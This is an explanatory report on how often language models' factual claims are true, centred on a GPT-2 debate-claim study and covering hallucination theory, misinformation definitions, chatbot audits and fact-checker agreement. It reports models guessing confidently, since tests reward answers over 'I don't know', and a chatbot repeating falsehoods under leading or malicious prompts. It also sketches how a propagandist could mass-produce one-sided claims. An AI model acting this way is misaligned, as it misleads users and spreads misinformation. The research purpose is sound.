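# How often language models' factual claims are true, and what that means for misinformation

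## Claims, truth labels and kinds of misinformation risk

Language models, the text-writing computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for almost any position. Their arguments are full of statements that sound factual, some true and some false. In *The workweek is the best time to start a family* (2020), Gretz, Bilu and colleagues at IBM Research had the language model GPT-2 write short claims about contested policies. One claim was that flu vaccinations "are associated with higher rates of adverse drug reactions and serious health ...". A professional debater who judged a sample of the output for the team labelled this claim false but common in public debate.

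That verdict raises the questions of how often such output is true and, when it is false, what a model adds to a claim that people already make without one. Opponents of vaccination were spreading versions of the flu claim long before GPT-2 existed, which makes it a common falsehood. An invented falsehood is one that the model made up and nobody had been spreading. A count of false statements doesn't distinguish between the two. Repeating a common falsehood might do little harm, because the claim has already spread, or more harm, because the audience is ready to believe it. The harm depends largely on who is using the model and for what purpose.

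### Why fluent text need not be true

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages with one objective, which *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives as predicting the next word from the words before it. To write, the model assigns a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that could come next, draws one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The model doesn't consult a source at any step. Training rewards text that resembles what people write, a good deal of which is wrong. GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page and still, as OpenAI noted, describe fires burning under water.

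Cleaner training text would not eliminate false claims. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

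Their proof compares writing with an easier task: sorting valid statements from errors when the two come in equal numbers. Any model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The two error rates then obey

share of errors in the writing ≥ 2 × share of mistakes in the sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, usually small after the initial training. Take a birthday that never appears in that text. The sorting can do no better than a coin toss, so its mistake rate is about one half; wrong dates outnumber the right one by 364 to 1, so V/E is tiny; and the share of errors in the writing comes out close to 100 percent. A related result covers facts that the training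 text contains only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in it appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Chatbots then go through post-training, further training that shapes how they answer. This training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess.

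The flu claim probably came from falsehoods repeated in the training text rather than from guessing. The proof assumes error-free training text, but the web contains many errors. When many pages repeat the same falsehood, a model that reproduces it has predicted its training text well. Guessing explains invented falsehoods better than common ones, and the remedies also differ. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several post-training methods reduce the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. GPT-2 was not trained with any of these methods, which is one reason to be cautious about applying results from 2020 to the chatbots of 2026.

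### Opinions, checkable claims and unverifiable ones

To measure how often a model's claims are true, researchers first have to decide which ones could be true or false. The claims here are mostly argument claims, which are short statements supporting one side of a debate. The main distinction is between factual claims and opinions. Gretz and colleagues told their labellers to treat a claim as factual if data and observations could probably prove or disprove it, and as an opinion if it is hard to verify objectively.

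In this literature, a "factual" claim is one that can be checked, whether or not it is correct. "Gambling is an important basic right" is an opinion by this test. The instructions class "Global warming does not harm the environment" as factual, though they describe it as probably untrue.

Some statements are phrased as facts but cannot be fact-checked when they are made. In the spring of 2020, the IBM team asked GPT-2 for claims about COVID-19 drug development, and one was that the vaccine would be very effective compared with other vaccines. No approved vaccine existed, so no available evidence could settle the claim, but it became checkable within about a year. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, a 2024 survey, explains that whether a claim can be given a verdict depends largely on the available evidence. The same statement can therefore move from unverifiable to checkable as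 evidence becomes available.

Opinions that contain facts are harder to label in practice. *AFaCTA* (2024), a paper on using language models to help label claims, counts a sentence as factual if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even if it also expresses an opinion. For example, GPT-2 generated the argument that we should not abandon chain stores because they give the community a steady supply of goods. The recommendation is an opinion, but the reason given for it can be checked. The word "explicitly" excludes facts that a sentence only presupposes. "The pizza is delicious" presupposes that pizza is food, but *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) classes it as an opinion because the sentence does not state that fact. Another criterion in that paper's guidelines is whether a statement has enough specific detail for a fact-checker to know how to verify it.

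Checkable claims also differ in whether they are worth checking. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) sorts sentences from US presidential debates, and separates factual claims the public would want checked, such as one about a monthly loss of 163,000 jobs, from those it would not, such as a candidate's remark about shaking hands in Toledo the day before. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) treats claims from personal experience as uncheckable, which would rule out the Toledo remark.

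These choices affect the false share of a model's output, which is the proportion of checked claims labeled "false". One of GPT-2's true claims, for example, was that speed limits are meant to reduce road deaths. Including enough truisms like that lowers the false share without making the model more reliable.

### False, unsupported and misleading

A false claim is one that the evidence contradicts. For scientific claims, the test in the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) is inconsistency with the weight of accepted scientific evidence "at the time", so whether a claim counts as false can change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, but it later shifted to spread through the air. A model trained on old text can repeat a statement that fit the accepted evidence when it was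 written but no longer does.

A claim is unsupported if its cited source does not back it up. For example, a chatbot might write that flu vaccination reduces hospital admissions and link to a paper about measles. The claim may well be true even though the citation does not support it. A reader can identify an unsupported claim by checking the source, but needs evidence against the claim itself to call it false. Studies that count unsupported claims as false will overstate how often models are wrong.

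True statements can also mislead. A writer can deceive readers without writing anything false by listing every illness that people reported in the week after a flu injection and leaving out how many people fell ill that week without one. Psychologists call this paltering. The flu claim is a borderline case. It gives no baseline for the higher rates, and compared with no injection at all, a vaccine does produce more sore arms, so part of the claim is almost trivially true if read literally. The phrase "serious health complications" makes the claim alarming, and a checker would have to test that part. Gretz and colleagues printed the debater's verdict without the evidence for it, so we can't tell which reading the debater had in mind.

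Most researchers count misleading truths as misinformation. Of the 150 academic experts surveyed in *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay et al., 2023), 43 percent defined the term as "false and misleading information", and another 30 percent chose the same definition with "spread unintentionally" added. Only 11 percent limited it to false information. According to the survey, most experiments nevertheless use news that fact-checkers have found to be false. Counts of a model's false claims also miss misleading truths, so a model could score perfectly on accuracy and still mislead.

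The 30 percent who added "unintentionally" were following an older distinction. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines misinformation as false information that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation as false information that they knowingly share to cause it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also separates the two by intent. The National Academies committee left intent out of its definition because intent belongs to the person who creates or shares a statement and is often impossible to establish. That choice is more practical for machine-written text. In this report, misinformation means false or misleading content of any origin, and disinformation means the part of it that somebody spreads in order to deceive. GPT-2's flu claim was therefore misinformation as soon as the program produced it, and it would also be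 disinformation if someone posted it to deceive people.

### Three routes to harm

A user may ask a chatbot a question in good faith and be misled by a wrong answer. The user may also be misled when the question already contains a falsehood and the chatbot repeats or elaborates on it. In a third case, somebody may deliberately use the model to write falsehoods that mislead other people.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, builds its chatbot tests around much the same division. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard puts each false claim to a chatbot as an "innocent user" who wants the facts, as a user who assumes the claim is true and asks for details, and as a "malign actor" who wants misinformation written. In April 2026, it tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, this way with ten false claims about the war in Iran (NewsGuard, 2026). In one leading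 question, reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*, NewsGuard treated as fact the claim that the German chancellor Friedrich Merz had bought a Boeing to use as a bunker-buster.

Le Chat repeated the falsehoods in half of its English answers, but the rate varied with the type of prompt. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports rates of about 10 percent for neutral questions, 60 percent for leading ones and 80 percent for malicious requests. With ten claims, those rates amount to roughly one, six and eight answers out of ten. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between one and eight is hard to attribute to chance.

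A truth rate from one route does not carry over to another. The 50 percent figure is an average over a mix of prompts that NewsGuard chose, and a public that mostly asked neutral questions would see far fewer falsehoods. Critics have complained that the leading and malign prompts are there to provoke errors. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users do arrive with assumptions and agendas. That is a fair reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but it doesn't justify quoting the average as if it described ordinary use. Even the 10 percent figure doesn't measure how often everyday answers are false, because every claim in the test was already false. The GPT-2 study has a different limitation, which is that it requested arguments on one side of a debate. Such a request is neither a sincere question nor an order to lie, so the results provide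 little direct evidence about either.

Whether it matters that a falsehood is common also depends on the route. Someone who asks in good faith may have heard the flu claim and want to know if it is right, so a chatbot that repeats it fails when a correction might have helped. A propagandist doesn't need a model to think up the claim, but can use one to spread it in large volume. By NewsGuard's count, the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims (about 17,000 articles per claim), and many of the articles were AI-generated.

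### The release debate of 2019

Deliberate misuse was the first of these worries to attract wide attention. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and flood social media with abuse or spam. A few months later, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) presented Grover in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Grover could write a whole news article from a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", and it cost about $25,000 to train.

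Many academics thought OpenAI was overreacting. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative response from language researchers, who said the model was nothing special and suspected a bid for publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate. Zellers and colleagues shared this fear but favored releasing such models, because keeping them private would deprive defenders of their best tool. Their model, Grover, could tell its own articles from human-written news with 92 percent accuracy, against 73 percent for the best rival detector.

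As Zellers and colleagues acknowledged, that argument has a gap, because their detectors relied mainly on statistical traces in the wording and did not check claims against evidence. Such a detector can help establish who wrote an article but not whether it is true, so the flu claim would pass if a person typed it out by hand.

In one experiment, the language model Grover was given the headlines and other details of 100 articles from propaganda sites and wrote new versions. Paid raters then scored both sets for trustworthiness. The human originals averaged 2.19 out of 3 and Grover's versions 2.42. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a matter of style. The experiment didn't measure whether they believed it. Still, Grover made themes that were already in circulation look more respectable.

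OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and published the full model in November 2019. By then, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, had found minimal evidence of misuse, though they warned that they could not easily see what states or skilled criminal groups were doing. They also reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain in which readers noticed inaccuracies in GPT-2's news stories but explained them away and rated the stories credible because they seemed plausible. If readers excuse errors this way, the truth of a model's claims may matter less to a propagandist than one would hope. But nobody in this debate had counted how many of the claims were true, and Gretz and colleagues cited the concern over fake news as their reason for checking.

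## Hand-labelled argument claims from GPT-2

Gretz and colleagues counted how many of GPT-2's claims were true, but only for a sample of 63. Their main aim was to build a system that takes a policy proposal, such as "We should increase the use of telemedicine", and returns a short claim for or against it. The truth labels take up a few paragraphs of the paper. They filtered the claims in several rounds before labelling, and each round changed the mix of true and false claims that reached the labeller.

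### From policy topic to claim

The team used the version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the second smallest of the four that OpenAI released. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on debate topics paired with claims about them. When they gave the model a new topic, it continued with a claim about that topic.

The team trained one model, GPT-Rank, on 10,669 arguments, mostly one or two sentences long, that had scored highly for quality in earlier work. They trained another, GPT-LN-FWS, on 55,024 newspaper claims that people had picked out of an archive of about 400 million articles. Its prompt also contained the first sentence of the Wikipedia page on the topic (FWS stands for "first Wikipedia sentence"), which reduced nonsense. Without that sentence, the newspaper-trained model had generated "The human condition is the greatest human achievement"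 as an argument about subsidising a mission to Mars.

Seven crowd workers then judged each text on whether a human would plausibly make the statement. A text passed if at least 70 percent of them said yes. Workers also judged whether the texts that passed took a side on the topic. On the 35 topics used for development, 73.1 percent of the texts from GPT-LN-FWS were plausible and took a side, compared with 51.4 percent of those from GPT-Rank.

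A claim could count as plausible even if it was false. The guidelines told workers to accept "global warming does not harm the environment", which is probably false, because somebody might well say it. Workers rejected "free newspapers reduce crime", which is also very likely false, though a researcher could check it. The filter therefore removed many falsehoods that don't sound like things people say, so the sample that reached the truth labeller already leaned towards common falsehoods rather than invented ones.

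### Sorting facts from opinions

From the texts that passed, the team drew 200 per model and asked crowd workers to call each one factual or an opinion. The workers often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two workers each call half of the texts factual at random, they agree 50 percent of the time. A kappa of 0.25 would then mean that they agreed about 63 percent of the time. The workers reached a kappa of 0.81 when judging which side a text took.

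The examples in the guidelines show why this sorting was hard. "Multi-level marketing is a legitimate strategy" counts as an opinion, while the claim that school vouchers are the most effective way to improve student achievement counts as factual, even though testing it would mean comparing vouchers with every other method. Two annotators had similar trouble with scientific claims in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026). They agreed that "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" was worth checking, but most of their disagreements were about claims that can be read in more than one way.

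Gretz and colleagues handled the disagreement by counting only labels that at least 70 percent of the workers chose. That gave 70 factual texts and 63 opinions for GPT-Rank, and 46 factual texts and 105 opinions for GPT-LN-FWS. The other 116 of the 400 texts had no clear label. The two models probably differ because of their training data. The debate arguments tend to spell out a cause and an effect. The newspaper claims are short and often give a journalist's view, so the model trained on them produced lines like "the gender pay gap is unfair". Many such lines would fit almost any topic, and the team judged 54 texts in a sample of 100 to be generic in this way.

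### The truth labels

A professional debater then labelled a random sample of the factual texts, 23 from GPT-LN-FWS and 40 from GPT-Rank. The debater also judged whether each false claim was common in public debate. The paper describes the debater as experienced in the task, but the labels come from one person rather than a fact-checking organisation. No second person labelled the same claims, so we can't know how often another labeller would have disagreed.

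| Debater's label | GPT-LN-FWS | GPT-Rank | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 13 | 21 | 34 |
| False | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| False and common in public debate (included in the row above) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Not factual, or a fact mixed with an opinion | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 23 | 40 | 63 |

Gretz and colleagues don't give the pooled column, the row for texts that were neither true nor false, or any of the percentages and intervals that follow. These are calculated from the published counts.

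Of the 63 pooled texts, 34 (54 percent) were true, with a 95 percent interval of about 42 to 66 percent. The interval accounts for chance in which texts were sampled, but not for labelling mistakes. Seven texts (11 percent) were false, with an interval of about 5 to 21 percent. Three of those seven were common, but the interval for that share is about 16 to 75 percent, so we can't tell from this study whether most of GPT-2's false claims were already in circulation or only a few.

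The paper fairly describes the factual claims as "often, but certainly not always, factually true". The debater judged 54 percent true and 11 percent false. The rest were texts that the debater didn't consider purely factual, although at least 70 percent of the crowd workers had. Leaving those out, 34 of 41 claims were true (83 percent) and 7 were false (17 percent, with an interval of about 9 to 31). Either false share is correct, depending on whether those texts count as checked claims.

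### Sentences that mix fact and opinion

GPT-Rank had the larger share of texts in the "neither" category, 16 of 40 compared with 6 of 23. Its texts were about twice as long, which left more room for each to contain both an opinion and a fact. The chain-store argument is one such text, and the debater accepted its factual part as true.

Longer texts can be even harder to label. GPT-Rank wrote that mandatory flu vaccination "is a good thing", that it keeps children safe and protects those most in need, and that it can help provide a stronger immune system. The first claim is an opinion, the second is roughly right, and the third is doubtful if it means anything more than protection against flu. No single label fits all three, and a checker who labelled them separately would have several verdicts for one text.

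The totals depend heavily on how one classifies the 22 texts in the neither category. If all of them contained a true fact and nothing false, the pooled share of true texts would rise from 54 to 89 percent. If all of them contained a falsehood, the false share would rise from 11 to 46 percent. Neither extreme is likely, and the one mixed text that the paper breaks down contains a true fact. Still, the range between the extremes is much wider than the sampling intervals.

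### What 100 texts would contain

The percentages above describe texts that had passed several filters. Out of 100 unfiltered texts from GPT-LN-FWS, about 27 would be implausible or take no side. Of the remaining 73, the crowd would call about 38 opinions, fail to agree on another 18, and call about 17 factual. At the debater's rates, about 10 of those 17 would be clearly true, 3 would be false, and 4 would not be factual claims.

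The 3 is uncertain because it rests on only four false claims, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 1 to 6. It probably also undercounts the false statements in the raw output, because nobody checked the implausible texts or the ones the crowd couldn't agree on, and some of those must be false.

The 73.1 percent pass rate comes from the development topics, but several of the claims the debater labelled, including the one about flu vaccines, belong to a separate set of 96 test topics. On those, the team used a ranking program to keep the best 7 of every 20 texts, and 79.5 percent passed. Using that rate still gives an estimate of about 10 true claims and 3 false ones. The same calculation for GPT-Rank gives about 9 true and 1 false.

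### Doubtful verdicts

Gretz and colleagues quote only a few of the labelled claims, and some of the verdicts are open to question. For example, the debater marked as true a claim that rat poisons "have been linked" to Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and migraines. Gretz and colleagues give it as an example of a more evidence-based fact.

Pesticides in general are linked to Parkinson's. In *Revisiting the Association of Pesticide Exposure and Parkinson's Disease*, da Silva, Abreu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 124 studies and found that people exposed to any kind of pesticide had 1.8 times the odds of having the disease. But insecticides, herbicides and fungicides were the only types they could analyse separately, because most of the studies don't describe exposure to rat poison. A search of the medical database PubMed found no study linking rat poison to Alzheimer's or migraine,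 though a single search can easily miss one. The claim's wording makes it hard to refute, since one weak study would be enough to say that two things "have been linked". On this evidence, "unverifiable" seems a better label than "true".

The false labels have the opposite problem, because each of the three common falsehoods contains some truth. The flu claim mentions "serious health complications". According to the CDC, the US public health agency, some studies have found a possible small association between flu injections and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, at fewer than one or two cases per million people vaccinated. Other studies found none. The claim could be defended as literally true, but it would give a reader deciding whether to get vaccinated a badly wrong idea of the risk.

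Another claim was that "poly-amorous relationships are linked to higher levels of sexual risk". Whether that is false depends on whom polyamorous people are compared with. *How Do People Maintain Consensual Non-Monogamy?* cites evidence that people with several partners at once report more sexually transmitted infections than people with one. It also notes that infidelity appears riskier than openly agreed arrangements, because people who cheat are less likely to practise safe sex. The debater also called the claim common, which has better support. In *Dimming the “Halo” Around Monogamy*, a study of stigma, participants rated people in polyamorous relationships as more likely to have a sexually transmitted infection than monogamous people.

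The last of the three claims was that "the alternative vote would cause voters to be disenfranchised". Under the alternative vote, people rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Nobody loses the right to vote, so the claim is false if taken literally. But a ballot can drop out of the count once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated, which may be what opponents of the system mean.

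Three examples are too few to generalise from, but falsehoods with some truth in them plausibly last longer in public debate than ones without. Because such claims are partly true, a stricter or more lenient labeller could have changed the results noticeably. Moving just the flu and polyamory claims out of the false category would lower the pooled false share from 11 to 8 percent.

### Whether the claims were new

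The debater judged whether a claim was common from their impression of public debate, without doing a search. The four false claims they didn't label as common may be inventions, or they may be claims people make that the debater hadn't come across. The paper doesn't quote any of them.

Gretz and colleagues checked for novelty more systematically, on different texts. They took 169 claims from an earlier version of the newspaper-trained model, without the Wikipedia sentence. They then used a program that scores similarity of meaning to compare these with claims people had collected from newspapers on the same topics. Only 20 had a close match, and the team concluded that GPT-2's claims tend to be novel.

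That conclusion goes too far if "novel" means that nobody had made the claim before. The comparison covered only a collection of newspaper claims, not social media, campaign leaflets or everyday conversation. The program could also match claims with opposite meanings, as when it paired "natural gas has positive effects on the environment" with a newspaper claim that its effect can be negative. And the check covered claims of every kind, including opinions, so it shows little about false claims in particular.

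The comparison does support the suspicion that claims people were already making passed the plausibility filter more easily. Of the 20 claims with a match, 19 were both plausible and on one side of the debate, compared with 95 of the 149 claims without a match (64 percent).

The team also asked crowd workers which claim in each pair most people would prefer to use in a discussion. Over all 169 pairs, workers chose the newspaper claim 71 times and GPT-2's 57 times, and rated the rest about even. In the 20 closely matched pairs, they chose GPT-2's version 13 times and the newspaper's 4 times. (The paper lists another 4 as even, so one of its counts must be off by one.) The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even a small model from 2019 could sometimes phrase a familiar point better than the newspapers had, which would be useful to a propagandist whether or not the point was true.

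### Topics newer than the model

GPT-2's training text predates the COVID-19 pandemic, so the team could test how the model handled a subject missing from that text. In 2020, they used GPT-LN-FWS to generate 20 texts on each of two topics.

Only 4 of the 20 claims GPT-2 generated on whether to subsidise COVID-19 drug development were coherent and relevant. Many of the others were about HIV or alluded to the opioid crisis, and one was that "the use of artificial sweeteners in food should be a crime". On whether face masks should be mandatory, 12 of the 20 were coherent and relevant. The team attributes this to people having discussed masks in connection with earlier diseases, which gave the model relevant text to draw on. Some of the failures still mentioned Ebola, diarrhoea or mosquito bites.

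These 40 texts show that GPT-2 was a poor tool for making up claims about a new event, though nobody labelled the texts for truth. Its better attempts were generic or carried over from older debates, such as the claim that face masks are the best way to keep people safe. Such a claim could be true of one disease and false of another, and the model had no information about the new one.

### Would both sides expose a false claim?

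In a short ethical note at the end of the paper, Gretz and colleagues accept that argument generation could be misused to produce false assertions automatically. They say the way to address this is for researchers to better understand the properties of such text. They add that their system can generate arguments for both sides of a topic, so "if one side is misrepresented, it would be easily uncovered".

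A person who wants to mislead others has no reason to publish both sides. The team's tools included a program that scores whether a claim supports or opposes a topic, and a propagandist could use it to keep only the claims on one side. The low share of false claims isn't much of an obstacle either. At about 3 in 100, 10,000 texts would contain roughly 300 false claims, and the propagandist could pick out the most convincing.

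Even a reader who saw both sides might not learn which claims were false, because GPT-2's texts don't respond to one another. A reader who saw the flu claim beside GPT-Rank's argument that mandatory vaccination keeps children safe would have a reason for each side but still couldn't tell whether the vaccine causes serious complications.

Opposing arguments can help people judge claims when the arguments engage with each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after hearing from the language model GPT-4o. In one condition, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources and taking questions, and accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. In the other, a single copy argued for a side assigned at random, and accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0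 percent. Accuracy fell most when the single copy argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. After those 140 sessions, 49.3 percent of the answers were still right.

Judgements were more accurate with two sides than with one, as the ethical note partly assumes. But about 30 percent of the final judgements were wrong even after a debate with sources and questions. GPT-2's one-line claims come with neither, so "easily uncovered" is too optimistic.

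Balance can also make a weak position look stronger than it is. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) ran three experiments in which they showed 887 people, mostly university students, mock television discussions about vaccination against a fictitious disease. Each discussion included someone who argued against the vaccine, and in all three experiments participants were less willing to get vaccinated afterwards. The drop was smaller when a defender of the vaccine rebutted the arguments, but adding more defenders didn't reliably help. Similarly, in an experiment in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, news articles that gave both sides of the climate debate equal weight lowered readers' estimates of how much scientists agree.

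In both studies, warning people about false balance beforehand reduced the harm. A system that generates arguments for both sides could include such a warning, but someone would first have to know which side had the weaker evidence.

### No repeat on a current model

Nobody appears to have repeated this design on a current model. Six differently worded searches of the preprint literature found no study in which a person labels a model's one-line debate claims as true or false and records which of the false ones are common. Recent work on machine-written arguments mostly measures other things. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and by language models on the same public controversies, and its human labels cover matters such as stance and how far the arguments overlap. *R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores factual quality, but as one part of an overall rating of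 each debate speech.

If the false share were again around 11 percent, a repeat would need only about 150 labelled claims to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. A second labeller would show how much the verdicts depend on who gives them. Measuring how many of the false claims are common would be harder, because a model that makes few false claims has to produce a great many texts before there are enough false claims to study.

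The closest recent setup is a persuasion experiment run in July 2026 and reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The researchers had gpt-5.6-terra argue for British policies in conversations with 1,500 adults and instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence. Among people who saw no disclosure about the chatbot, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. That figure can't be compared with GPT-2's 54 percent, because it measures how far people changed their minds, not how many of the model's claims were true.

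## How fact-checkers and automated systems rate machine-written claims

The GPT-2 study relied on a single debater, but later studies use professional fact-checkers, several raters per claim, or a second language model that can rate thousands of claims a day. The procedure is much the same in each case. The checker splits a text into separate claims, drops those that no evidence could settle, looks for evidence on the rest, and gives each a verdict.

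### From a sentence to a verdict

Every step involves choices that can change the result, even for one sentence. Reddit Answers, a search tool on the discussion site Reddit, summarizes users' comments. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), an audit of the tool, gives the example of an answer that tells someone to phone their provider because the company might reverse the charge and other users got results by disputing theirs. The audit splits this into three claims: a recommendation to phone, a statement that the company might reverse the charge, and a report that disputes have worked for other users.

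Suppose the answer quotes only one relevant comment, from a user who disputed a charge and got the money back. A checker who judges the sentence as a whole could pass it because the comment fits the general message, or fail it because one person is not several users, so the unsupported share is either 0 or 100 percent. If the checker splits the sentence into its three claims, the comment gives some support to the advice and to the point about reversible charges, but not to the claim that several users succeeded, so one claim in three is unsupported.

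Dropping uncheckable statements changes the result again. A fact-checker concerned with truth would treat the advice to phone as an opinion and leave it out, so the result would become one claim in two. Goyal and colleagues kept recommendations in because they were checking whether the comments supported each statement, not whether it was true.

They looked for that support in the comments quoted in the answer, the comments the tool listed as sources without quoting, and the eight most similar unused comments from the same threads. If a second user's success turned up in the last group, the whole sentence would be supported. The choice of labels can also keep the claim out of the unsupported count, because a checker with a "partly supported" label could apply it to the lone success story.

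### How far professional fact-checkers agree

Established fact-checkers rarely contradict each other outright. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) examined 22,349 articles from the American fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had rated. The two gave different ratings to 228 of them (30 percent), but after adjustment for minor differences between ratings, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. Wikipedia's article *Fact checking* describes Chloe Lim's smaller comparison of PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. They gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 statements both had checked (64 percent) and a close rating to another 22. They agreed well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on middle ratings such as "Half True".

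These figures probably overstate how consistent fact-checkers are, because fact-checkers choose what to check. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) looked at seven news organisations covering one US presidential debate. They checked 81 claims between them, but only 24 were checked by more than one organisation. On those 24, they nearly always reached the same conclusion. A claim that two newsrooms choose is likely to be prominent and specific enough to settle, whereas someone rating a chatbot's argument has to rate whatever the chatbot wrote.

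Agreement is lower when researchers give raters a fixed set of claims. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.7 million requests from users of the social network X asking the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a post. Professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time on a sample of 100 of these posts. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, agreement among experts verifying claims was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

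Experts can disagree even when they see the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each judged the same five medical claims against the same research abstracts, and their agreement, measured by kappa, stayed low after several rounds of changes to the task. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant abstract. This partly explains the low score, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is at least 64 percent when four-fifths of the labels are identical. Still, for two of the five claims, the experts disagreed about whether any abstract was relevant.

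Partly true claims are a common source of disagreement among raters. *NewsBench* gives the example of a statement that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. One rater may accept the main point while another rejects the word "all". Raters differ over what would prove a vague claim, such as GPT-2's that rat poisons "have been linked" to several diseases. They may also treat predictions differently. One checker could test GPT-2's claim that the alternative vote "would cause voters to be disenfranchised" against evidence from countries that already use the system, while another might set it aside as a forecast.

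Arguments about policy make many claims about what a proposal would do. Estimates of the share of false claims in this kind of text are therefore less certain than the record of Snopes and PolitiFact would suggest.

### The professional check of GPT-4 Turbo

The best-known professional fact-check of a persuasive model is in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Those in the treatment group discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to talk them out of it. The researchers grouped the theories by topic and picked representative conversations from each of the 11 major groups. They then hired a professional fact-checker to rate all 128 claims the model had made in those conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 true (99.2 percent), one misleading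 (0.8 percent) and none false.

If the 128 claims were independent, finding no false ones would be compatible with an actual error rate of up to about 3 percent. But the claims came in clusters of about 12, and a conversation with one error may well contain others, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers also chose the conversations as typical examples rather than at random, and only one person rated the claims, as in the GPT-2 study.

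GPT-4 Turbo also had an easy task. It was arguing for conclusions that the evidence supports, on subjects such as the 2020 US election and the COVID-19 pandemic. It could draw on many detailed rebuttals that journalists and officials had already published. A model arguing for a policy with mixed evidence has fewer strong facts to use, and one arguing for a falsehood has to stretch the facts, leave some out or invent new ones.

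In 1.2 percent of conversations, the participant named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, so the model had to argue against the evidence. Belief didn't fall in these cases, but there were so few that the estimated effect ranges from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52. Checking the model's claims in such conversations would give better evidence of how truthful it is under pressure than the 128 claims from ordinary debunking do.

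### Rating claims in bulk

Human fact-checking is too slow for large numbers of claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for political positions in conversations with British adults. The models made 466,769 fact-checkable claims, which GPT-4o extracted from their messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to any sources it had used. The process ran from 1 April to 18 May 2025, at a rate of nearly 10,000 claims a day.

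To test the method, the team hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 of the messages and score their accuracy. The researchers averaged the two people's results for each message and compared them with the model's. The correlation was 0.87 for claim counts and 0.84 for accuracy scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The fact-checkers' own accuracy scores correlated with each other less strongly, at about 0.67, according to the supplement from Hackenburg and colleagues. Some of this difference comes from averaging, which cancels out some of each person's quirks.

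The choice of messages probably raised the correlation. The team selected them so that the model's average accuracy ratings for them were spread evenly from 0 to 100. This tests the whole scale, but it is easier to tell a message that deserves 10 from one that deserves 90 than to tell 75 from 85. In the full set of claims, the mean score was 77, so low scores were much rarer than in the test. The comparison also used averages for whole messages, and a message with one true and one false claim can have the same average as a message with two half-true ones.

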